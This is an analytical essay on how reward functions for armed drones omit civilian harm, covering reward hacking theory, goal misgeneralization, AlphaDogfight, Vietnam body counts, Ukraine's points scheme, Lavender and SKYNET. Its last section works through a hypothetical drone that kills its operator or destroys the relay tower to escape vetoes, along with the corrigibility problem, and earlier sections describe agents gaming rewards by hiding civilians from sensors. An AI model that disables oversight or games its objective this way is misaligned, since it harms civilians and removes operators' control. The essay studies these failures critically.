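In an invented example, a target is worth 10 points and the drone fires two shots, each with a 60% chance of hitting. The chance that both miss is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the expected damage is 8.4 points. If there is only a 70% chance that the vehicle is military, the expected damage to the enemy falls to 5.9, and there is a 25% chance of destroying a civilian vehicle. The formula still gives 8.4, because it takes the target list as correct and the list leaves out the recogniser's uncertainty about each target.

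Deciding not to attack also gets little attention. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) requires every interceptor to have exactly one target, and the agent in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* must select a drone for each weapon at every decision. The standard assignment problem, by contrast, lets a target go unattacked, and some versions add a penalty for each weapon used, so holding fire scores better when a shot's expected benefit is smaller than the penalty. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) allows a defender to have no target and heavily penalizes interceptions that would come too late. These provisions help avoid wasted shots, but none of the formulas rewards calling off an attack because the target looks doubtful.

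Drone makers seldom publish their objectives, so the ones in research papers may not match what armies use. A company could also enforce civilian protections outside the reward, through a map or a human check. The published reward functions still show what researchers leave out when they aren't asked to include it.

### A convoy in a town

Suppose a drone finds a convoy of army vehicles driving through a town. Its reward is 10 points for each vehicle destroyed, minus 0.1 points for each minute taken. It can strike immediately, wait until the convoy has left the town, or go home. Waiting takes longer and lets some vehicles escape. All the figures are invented averages. The last two columns add a penalty of 2 points per civilian death.

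| Choice | Vehicles | Minutes | Civilian deaths | Score | With penalty, all civilians seen | With penalty, one in three seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until it leaves town | 2.4 | 40 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Strike in town | 3 | 5 | 6 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 25.5 |
| Go home | 0 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With no penalty, striking in town scores 9.5 points higher. The time term accounts for 3.5 of those points and the vehicles that would escape account for the other 6, so deleting the time term would not change the choice.

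If the reward function subtracts c points for each civilian death, the strike scores 29.5 − 6c and waiting scores 20 − 0.1c. Waiting scores higher when c is above about 1.6, which is less than a fifth of the value of a vehicle. Almost any designer who thought about civilians would set a higher penalty, so the main danger in this example is that nobody includes one.

The effect of a penalty for civilian deaths also depends on how many civilians the drone detects. If its sensors detect only one in three, its estimate is two deaths from the strike instead of six, and the penalty for each death has to be three times as high, about 4.8, to change the drone's choice. A penalty of 2 would work with perfect sensors but fail with these. If training also penalises only the deaths of detected civilians, the agent could learn to raise its score by approaching from an angle that hides civilians from its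 sensors. This would be specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

Going home scores below zero because the search took time, so the drone loses points whenever it finds a good reason not to attack. Without the option to wait, it would go home only if the penalty were above 5 points per death.

### What happens to the values a reward omits

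In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied the general conditions under which an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources prevent them from all rising together. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps increasing its score on that objective.

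If the machine settles at a final state, every attribute the reward function omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could still lower an omitted attribute further to raise one the reward function includes.

Suppose a commander values four things equally: vehicles destroyed, speed, the safety of friendly troops and the safety of civilians. Each has a score of at least zero, and limited resources mean that the squares of the four scores can add up to no more than 100. If each score starts at 5, the total is 20. A drone that maximises only vehicles destroyed and speed will raise both scores to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to zero. Its own score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total the commander cares about falls from 20 to 14.1.

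The main theorem is stronger. Under certain conditions, optimising any fixed objective that leaves something out will eventually push the person's overall welfare below any level one cares to name. The conditions are:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. This tends to hold when each extra unit of something is worth less, or costs more, than the last.
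- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The machine goes on optimising until it reaches the best possible score, or improves the score without limit.

A drone does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. Its battery and ammunition run out, and an attack can't kill more people than are within reach, so the theorem does not predict a massacre every time someone leaves a term out of the reward. The trade-off still applies, though. In the convoy example, the drone destroys more vehicles in less time by sacrificing the safety of the people in the town, and a better optimiser finds more of these trade-offs where they exist. On a stretch of front with tanks and no civilians, there is no such trade-off, and a reward that omits civilians may do no harm.

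Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found remedies. One is to make the machine leave unchanged every attribute its objective doesn't mention, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. Another is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, which works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Armies can revise an objective between missions, but they have little chance to do so during a five-minute attack with a jammed radio link.

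### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether improving the proxy reward could ever lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

Suppose the commander of the convoy mission prefers waiting to going home, and going home to striking in town. The original reward ranks striking in town first, so it is hackable. If someone removes the town strike from the drone's options, the reward ranks waiting above going home, as the commander does. It is then unhackable for the remaining options, although the formula still has no term for civilians.

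"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot. A householder values three clean rooms equally but rewards the robot for only two of them. This proxy reward is safe because switching from one set of clean rooms to another never raises the reward while lowering the true value. If the householder rewards only the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, so the proxy is hackable. Roughly, omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any single thing included. By that standard, a reward for destroying vehicles could safely omit civilians only if all the civilian lives at stake mattered less than one vehicle.

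The central theorem covers all policies, including those that choose partly at random. Over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is because a policy's total reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each situation. Two rewards that rank policies differently therefore increase in different directions, so some small change to almost any policy will raise one and lower the other.

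For any finite list of policies, some useful proxy reward is unhackable. This is a reason to give a drone a short list of approved plans rather than let it search freely for the best one, though someone still has to check that the proxy ranks the list correctly.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition behind their theorem may be too strict and that a hackable reward does not have to lead to hacking. The two misranked policies might be ones that no training process would reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, which starts from a base policy, such as existing practice. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, and hacking happens when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy.

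That definition helps explain why a bad objective can look good in the records. Suppose human crews have always waited for convoys to leave town before striking. In their records, destroying more vehicles goes with greater military success and few civilian deaths, so the number of vehicles destroyed looks like a good proxy. An agent that maximises that number can learn to strike convoys in town, which the crews never did.

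### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

In one experiment, an agent collected apples in a grid while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. The reward was correct: a point for each apple, a lost point for each monster attack and nothing for a shield. In training, each round lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present, so picking up shields was a good strategy. When researchers ran the agent for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on longer rounds, which included periods without monsters,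 did not have this problem.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a simpler case from the game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in some training levels made this less likely.

Suppose a drone's reward function heavily penalizes hitting civilian vehicles, but in every training scenario all the vehicles on the main road belong to the enemy. The agent may learn to attack whatever is on the main road. An inspector who reads the reward function will find nothing wrong with it, and the agent will get a perfect score when tested in the same scenarios. The fault is that none of the scenarios put a civilian vehicle on the main road, and a test would have to include one, such as a bus, to expose it.

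The evidence for goal misgeneralisation is weaker. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence of specification gaming, but described the known examples of goal misgeneralisation as sparse, open to interpretation and not harmful in themselves.

### EURISKO's fleet and the AlphaDogfight agents

The best-known early case of a program exploiting the rules of a combat game dates from 1981, before modern reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program EURISKO to design a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller. EURISKO tested designs in simulated battles and revised its own rules of thumb, arriving at a large fleet of small, slow, heavily armed ships. Experienced players thought the fleet looked absurd, but it won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and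 Lenat won again with a fleet that reportedly destroyed its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest.

Lenat gave himself somewhat more than half the credit for the first victory, because he spent a lot of time weeding out the program's bad ideas. It is also debatable whether this was specification gaming, since the aim was to win and the fleet won. But the rules put no value on the crews of the damaged ships, an omission that would matter if a real navy copied the tactic.

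The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 are much better documented. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had eight teams build programs to fly simulated F-16s in close combat. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons school by five fights to none. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks. The program turned straight at its opponent, fired and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Pilots in training normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on.

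Lockheed Martin's second-place agent gives some idea of where such tactics come from. The contest's built-in reward was for damaging the opponent, with nothing for flying smoothly. Pope and colleagues trained three separate policies for their agent and rewarded one for getting behind the enemy, as a fighter pilot would. The other two had no such reward and learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The designers had expected the reward terms to shape behaviour this way, so the result was hardly a malfunction.

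The simulation also gave the agents perfect information about their opponent. One expert at the event suspected the winner might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" of the simulation, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). The contest did not settle whether he was right.

DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights to December 2022. According to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024), the programme manager said that the earlier simulations had no rules to stop the agents exceeding the F-16's structural limits, and that the team added such rules shortly before the live flights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI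 flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the simulated agents had not yet trained on combat training rules either.

The X-62A's flight-critical software went through more than 100,000 lines of changes over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. In September 2023 the aircraft began practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes, about twenty times the closest distance in the 2020 simulations. Two pilots sat in the X-62A, and Overt Defense reports that they never had to take control back from the software. According to Breaking Defense (2024), DARPA said in a video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that information about who won is classified. The dogfights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*.

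These flights are good evidence that engineers can make a learned pilot stay within limits they have written down, with a great deal of work and with people on board. The flights did not test how the software would treat someone on the ground, because it was fighting another aircraft over a test range.

### Whether simulation exploits survive testing

Engineers reasonably object that exploits turn up in simulations because simulations are crude, and that a team that tests its product will find them. They also argue that any exploits the tests miss will usually fail on real hardware, because they depend on quirks of the simulation.

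The record supports much of this objection. Hadshar notes that most clear examples of specification gaming come from toy environments, and that none had been catastrophic by 2023. The fighters that ran away from each other were easy to spot, and the designers corrected them. Skalse and colleagues concede that, with some care, people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. The often-repeated story of a drone that killed its operator in a simulation described a thought experiment, so it is not evidence against the objection.

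A learned policy can also fail because of ordinary hardware problems. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) lists some of them, including inaccurate sensing and mechanical delays that simulators ignore. Pope and colleagues found that identical software gave very slightly different outputs on different types of graphics processor. Over a whole dogfight, those differences could turn a win into a loss. If a change of computer can do that, many tricks that depend on exact conditions will not work on a real aircraft. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory calls flying such agents critical for checking the simulator against live flight.

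Learned behaviour does transfer from simulation to flight when the task is simple enough. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an interceptor drone that was trained in simulation and then flown against a virtual target. In the first successful tests with a stationary target, the drone passed through the target in five of six attempts, sometimes with an error of a few metres. Engagements in training had ended at interception, but the test flights continued, and after passing through the target the drone turned hard to find it again. The turn was harmless with a virtual target, and a real interceptor might not survive the hit, but training had never scored what the drone did after reaching its target.

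The objection works best against exploits of the simulator's physics. A trick that depends on impossible acceleration or on perfect knowledge of the enemy's position will fail in real flight. But striking a convoy in town works as well in reality as in the simulation, because the vehicles really are closer together and easier to catch there. A more accurate simulator would only make the tactic more reliable.

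Testing could filter out a misspecified objective, but only if the testers measure more than the reward. Hadshar describes a case from American health care in which they evidently did not measure enough. A screening system deployed in 2019 used the cost of care as a proxy for how ill people were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the system rated Black patients as less ill than white patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system was in use on real patients and was doing well by its own measure.

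Gaps between a reward function and its intended goal may be harder to catch in more capable agents. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases, the true result improved along with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed. Hadshar reports that more capable agents in the same study strayed further from the intended goal. Tests of an early version could therefore be falsely reassuring.

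No public record shows an armed drone killing civilians because of a reward function learned in simulation, but few fielded drones appear to have learned this way, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that the omission is safe. To find the fault in the convoy drone, a tester would have to put civilians in the simulated town, count all of them, including those the drone's sensors missed, and check whether the agent ever gave up vehicles to spare them.

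## When armed forces count kills: recorded cases

Armies rewarded people for kills long before anyone trained a program to earn points for them. Soldiers usually know the purpose of a measure, information a trained agent may lack, yet some have still pursued the number at the expense of that purpose. The body count in Vietnam and Ukraine's points for drone units are both measures used to reward kills. Lavender in Gaza and SKYNET in Pakistan instead scored people on how closely they resembled known militants or couriers.

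### Body counts in Vietnam

American forces in Vietnam could rarely measure progress by the cities they captured, so they relied on statistics. The best known was the body count, the number of enemy dead that troops reported after a fight. It served as a measure of attrition. If communist forces lost people faster than they could replace them, they would shrink and might eventually give up.

Moïse writes in *The War in Numbers* that a low body count hurt an officer's chances of promotion in Vietnam. Officers commonly invented figures or counted civilians killed in crossfire as enemy troops. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion there and later led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that when he told callers he had no body count, they told him to make one up.

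In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 generals who had held commands in Vietnam. According to Jones (2026), 64% replied, and 61% of those said the kill counts were "often inflated". One wrote that many commanders had filed false reports "to prevent their own relief" (History News Network, *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*). The generals answered anonymously and had little to gain by discrediting their own war, so their answers are good evidence of false reporting.

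Officers could raise the body count by making up numbers or by killing more people, and there is strong evidence that the Ninth Infantry Division killed more people to raise its count in the Mekong Delta. During Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 of its own soldiers. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 enemy dead it claimed.

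The journalist Nick Turse (Type Investigations, 2008) found letters in the National Archives from a sergeant who had served in the division. The sergeant wrote that helicopter crews would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran, then shoot him for running. When an artillery observer refused to fire on a village because the map marked it as populated, the battalion commander would declare, falsely according to the sergeant, that the unit was in contact with the enemy, which cleared the observer to fire. The commander could bypass the safeguard because it depended on his own radio report.

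The sergeant knew of no direct order to shoot civilians. He blamed commanders who constantly demanded a big body count. Jeffrey Record, an American adviser elsewhere in the delta, watched gunships kill six or seven boys who were tending water buffalo. He wrote that the official count of enemy dead included the boys and the buffalo.

Ira Hunt, a senior officer in the division, denied that pressure for a high count had led to mass killing and said that his men had done their best to protect civilians. Army officials attributed the missing weapons to the swampy ground and the many fights at night or from the air, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*. This probably explains part of the gap. But Edwin Deagle, an officer in the division who analysed its figures, found that one of its ten infantry battalions had captured 40% of the weapons. Although the battalions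 may have had different tasks, they were fighting in the same delta.

The Army's own documents support the sergeant's account. In an internal review of his first letter, the Army said that if leave and decorations depended on body counts, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would seem "practically irresistible". The Army's inspector general later wrote that civilian deaths in the operation might have reached 5,000 to 7,000.

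Some historians think the national totals were not far wrong. A writer for War on the Rocks puts the error at no more than 15 or 20 percent, partly because more of the count came from artillery and bombing than from small patrols, and assessments of those strikes were more cautious. Moïse thinks the counts were wildly exaggerated, but that the enemy dead Americans could not count at least roughly balanced the false claims. Either way, a total can be about right while including thousands of people who were not enemy fighters. The War on the Rocks writer argues that the real flaw was the strategy, which depended on how many soldiers North Vietnam was willing to send. If so, even an accurate count would have been a poor proxy for winning.

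In a milder case from the same war, American advisers began in 1964 to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. Moïse cites a Vietnamese naval officer who recalled that the patrols then concentrated on crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, instead of on areas where they were more likely to find the enemy. The searches were real, but the patrols became less useful as the number of searches rose.

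### Ukraine's points for drone units

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, gives units points for verified hits. Units submit video of each strike, and Brave1, a government agency for military technology, verifies the hit and awards the points, according to UNITED24 Media (2025). Since August 2025, units have been able to spend their points on drones and jamming equipment in an online store, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. Brave1's chief executive told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that units receive more the more they destroy.

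The points stand for damage to the Russian army, weighted by what Ukraine's command most wants destroyed at the time. Officials steer units by changing how many points each target is worth. By August 2025 a tank was worth only 8 points and a drone pilot 25, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Laichter (2026) reported in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* that the defence ministry announced a further change on 4 December 2026. Short-range air defence units would earn five times the usual points for a propeller-driven attack drone if they downed a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5.

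The scheme first covered drone strikes, then expanded to reconnaissance and ground robots. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence later added snipers, some air defence missions and a points multiplier for innovation. It also planned to adjust points for the range of a hit, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed this kind of regular revision as one remedy for an incomplete objective. It works here because the people being scored act slowly and visibly enough for officials to notice when a points value is wrong.

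Officials say the scheme works. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said it had changed the approach to warfare by giving units a direct reason to work for results, according to dev.ua. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026) gives the official totals for 2025 as 820,000 targets hit and 240,000 confirmed kills. Fedorov said in *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) that about 95% of drone units take part. Mukhina (2026) reported in Euromaidan Press that units had ordered over $2 billion of equipment from the store by November 2026.

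These figures are good evidence that units want the points, but much weaker evidence that the points caused the hits, since more drones and more careful filming would also raise the number of verified hits. The government runs the scheme, checks the videos and publishes the totals itself. Still, a video is far harder to fake than a number reported by radio, so Ukraine's count is probably more reliable than the American count in Vietnam.

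In July 2025 a few soldiers complained to the BBC that units seeking points spent too much time trying to claim one another's hits, or deliberately struck vehicles that were already disabled. The second practice is a clear example of gaming, but the evidence for it is only these soldiers' impressions, and nobody has published a count of such strikes.

Rewarding hits with weapons could also be self-reinforcing. A unit with many drones gets more hits, which earn it more drones, while a unit on a quiet stretch of front has less to film. Alieksieiev (2026) reported in *Федоров анонсував новий стандарт забезпечення Сил оборони дронами* that in June 2026 the ministry introduced a guaranteed minimum monthly supply of drones because supply was uneven between brigades. Fedorov did not blame the points in his announcement, and supply might have been uneven without them.

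It is not publicly known whether the videos submitted for points also train targeting models. Officials have described using the scheme's data to verify hits and to analyse how well each type of equipment performs, and neither use requires training such a model. Ukraine does collect drone footage to train AI. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a separate Ukrainian system, OCHI, had gathered two million hours of footage from drone crews.

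If the points videos became training data, the scoring rules would become part of a drone's kill objective. The videos would mostly show targets that crews chose to attack and could get approved, with few examples of people or vehicles that crews had looked at and left alone. If a verifier wrongly accepted a farm truck as an army vehicle, the truck would enter the training set with that official label.

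### Lavender: a score for almost everyone in Gaza

In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza described a program that rated almost everyone there from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched the rest of the population for people with similar ones. At its peak it marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

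The army used a high score as a proxy for membership of an armed group, and membership as a proxy for being worth bombing. Before this war, it had reserved strikes on private homes for senior commanders. After Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, the officers said, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Analysts could not investigate so many people one by one, so the army used the program for much of the work.

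About two weeks into the Gaza war, Israeli army staff checked several hundred of the Lavender targeting system's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. If the same error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no such affiliation.

The true number of errors could have been higher, because not everyone affiliated with Hamas fights for it. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as correctly identified. The program also mistakenly flagged people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who were using a phone that had once belonged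 to a militant.

A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at them to bring more. Another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The 90% precision figure came from one sample, and lowering the threshold would normally reduce precision. By the threshold formula, attacking a person who is 90% likely to be a militant implies that a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as letting a militant go. The implied ratio would have been smaller for the extra people included under a lower threshold.

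The army's rules limited civilian deaths, whereas the published reward functions for combat leave them out. In the first weeks, the officers said, the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The limit for juniors later fell to five and then rose again. If officers applied the initial limit as described, without weighing each case, a strike expected to kill 14 civilians was as acceptable as one expected to kill none. Another program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house, because he was easier to find there. A penalty for each civilian death would have favoured waiting until he left.

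B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice on the line that the person was male, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one given to his son, so it did little to confirm the target's identity. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that unless a model is nearly certain, other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, should confirm the identification.

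The Israel Defense Forces deny most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. According to the statement, analysts must check each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The IDF also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

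That denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture given in 2023, before the war, by the officer who headed the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Much of the dispute is therefore about what analysts did with the output.

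Later reporting supports the account of the civilian limits. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law. The claims about the 20-second reviews and the moving threshold still rest only on the accounts of anonymous officers, who had first-hand knowledge and broadly agree. Outsiders have not had the access to Lavender's records needed to settle the matter.

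### SKYNET: seven couriers and 55 million phones

SKYNET was an American attempt to find al-Qaeda's couriers from phone records. The best source is *SKYNET* (2015), a set of National Security Agency slides dated June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked. Couriers carried messages by hand between people who avoided phones, so following one could lead to a leader. The agency had records from about 55 million phones in Pakistan, and seven known couriers to learn from.

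The model compared phones by how their owners travelled and made calls. To test it, analysts hid one courier at a time, trained the model on the other six, and compared the hidden one's score with those of 100,000 random phones. When they set the threshold so that the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. After they added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", this rate fell to 0.008%.

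Across 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 500 (an invented figure), the version with the 0.008% rate would have found 250 of them, and about 5% of the phones it flagged would have belonged to couriers. Lavender's reported 10% error rate can't be compared directly with SKYNET's 0.008%, because Lavender's is a share of the people it flagged, while SKYNET's is a share of all the phones that didn't belong to couriers.

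Seven people are also too few to test on, because each courier whose score crosses the threshold changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. For the extra examples, analysts had kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so the model may partly have learned what analysts already found suspicious.

When the analysts ran the model on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring ones were already under surveillance. Fewer than one would be expected by chance. This shows the model had found a real pattern, but not that the other 479 phones belonged to couriers. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, but he denied being one. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and reporters who visit militants travel much as couriers do.

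In 2016 Ars Technica's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* linked these results to American drone strikes. The data scientist Patrick Ball called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. His objection to the testing is sound, but the claim about deaths goes well beyond the slides, which describe the results as preliminary and do not mention strikes. No public evidence connects a SKYNET score to a particular death, and an agency hunting for leaders has good reason to keep a courier alive. Martin Robbins also disputed the press accounts in The Guardian, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*.

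### Objectives, perception and choices

People fired the weapons or approved the strikes in Vietnam, Ukraine and Gaza, and SKYNET produced a ranking that analysts read, so none of these cases involves an autonomous drone exploiting a flaw in its reward. The cases differ in what went wrong.

| Case | Wrong objective | Wrong perception | People accepting more civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam body counts | Yes, a dead farmer could raise the count | Some, such as taking farmers' black clothing for a uniform | Yes, in the Ninth Division |
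| Ukraine's points | A few reports of strikes on disabled vehicles | Not shown | Not shown |
| Lavender | Partly, through loose labels and pressure for more targets | Yes, by the officers' account | Yes, by the officers' account; the IDF says it followed the law |
| SKYNET | Partly, as travel patterns stood in for being a courier | Very likely, given the test results | No strike traced to it |

Better target recognition by Lavender, the case people most often cite as an AI failure, would have prevented only a small part of the harm the officers described. One of them gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army strikes 100 such houses and 10 of the marked men are not militants. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians, including the 10 misidentified men. Perfect recognition would have spared the 110 civilians in the 10 mistaken houses, but the other 900 would still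 have died because the army chose to bomb militants at home with their families.

Vietnam is the case closest to the theory, because soldiers found ways to raise the body count that defeated its purpose. The ratio of bodies to captured weapons was a warning sign that anyone could have calculated from the division's records. According to David Hackworth, who commanded one of the battalions, Hunt left that ratio out when he recommended a citation based on a huge kill ratio.

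## When the operator's veto costs the machine points

In the Mekong Delta, a battalion commander could get around the rule against shelling villages by making a false radio report. In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference about a drone that attacked its operator to avoid being vetoed. No such drone had existed, even in simulation, but the colonel maintained that something like it could happen. Whether he was right depends mostly on how a drone is scored and what it does when its operator doesn't respond.

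### Colonel Hamilton's drone

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May, Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a person making the final decision on each strike. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* quotes the Society's summary. In his account, the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so every refusal deprived it of points, and it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it.

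News outlets around the world picked up the story at the start of June. On 2 June the Society updated its summary to report that Hamilton had said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that this was a "plausible outcome". An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

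Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, rated the original claim false. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) is slightly more cautious. Full Fact could not verify exactly which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, but it found no evidence that the incident happened as Hamilton first described it. The War Zone adds that the Air Force's press office might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base. That is possible, but the story's only source has withdrawn it, so there is no good reason to believe the first version.

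### What a veto is worth

Suppose a drone finds 20 missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes 30% of the strikes. (The figures in this example are invented.) If the drone obeys, it destroys 14 sites and earns 140 points. If it removes the veto before the first decision, it destroys all 20 and earns 200. The veto lowers its score by 60 points, so a penalty for harming the operator will change the highest-scoring choice only if the penalty is larger than 60.

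More generally, the penalty has to exceed the points per target, times the number of targets, times the share the operator vetoes. Designers would probably set the penalty once, while the number of targets and the share of vetoes change from mission to mission. A penalty of 100 points is enough in this example, but it is too small on a mission with 50 targets, where the drone loses 150 points to the same operator's vetoes. It is also too small if a stricter operator vetoes 60% of the original 20 strikes, because the drone then loses 120 points. The drone therefore gains more by removing an operator who vetoes more strikes.

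A very large penalty can deter the drone from harming its operator, but it covers only the actions it names. The drone can still avoid a veto by destroying the communications tower, flying behind a hill that blocks the radio signal, or firing before the answer arrives. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that this is a general weakness of penalties. The system still scores higher if it escapes correction, so the penalty only redirects its search to methods the designers did not think to forbid. The paper compares this to fixing a bread-burning toaster by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

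The story also depends on what the drone does when it receives no answer. If each strike needs a "yes", a drone that has killed its operator gets no more approvals and scores zero, which is much worse than 140. Killing the operator raises its score only if the drone treats no answer as permission, like a supervised weapon that attacks unless someone stops it. In Hamilton's account, a person gave the final go-ahead, yet the drone gained by killing that person. Both can be true only if the software could fire without the go-ahead. The War Zone raised much the same problem when it asked whether the drone could rewrite its own parameters, and why its designers had deducted points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks.

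If a drone needs its operator's approval before it strikes, an enemy can stop it by jamming its radio. That pushes designers towards letting the drone strike unless the operator vetoes it. Under that default, a drone rewarded for kills can score more points by preventing the veto from reaching it.

### Paying only for approved strikes

Designers could instead award 10 points for a strike only when the operator has approved it. Destroying the tower would then earn nothing, and obeying the operator would again earn 140.

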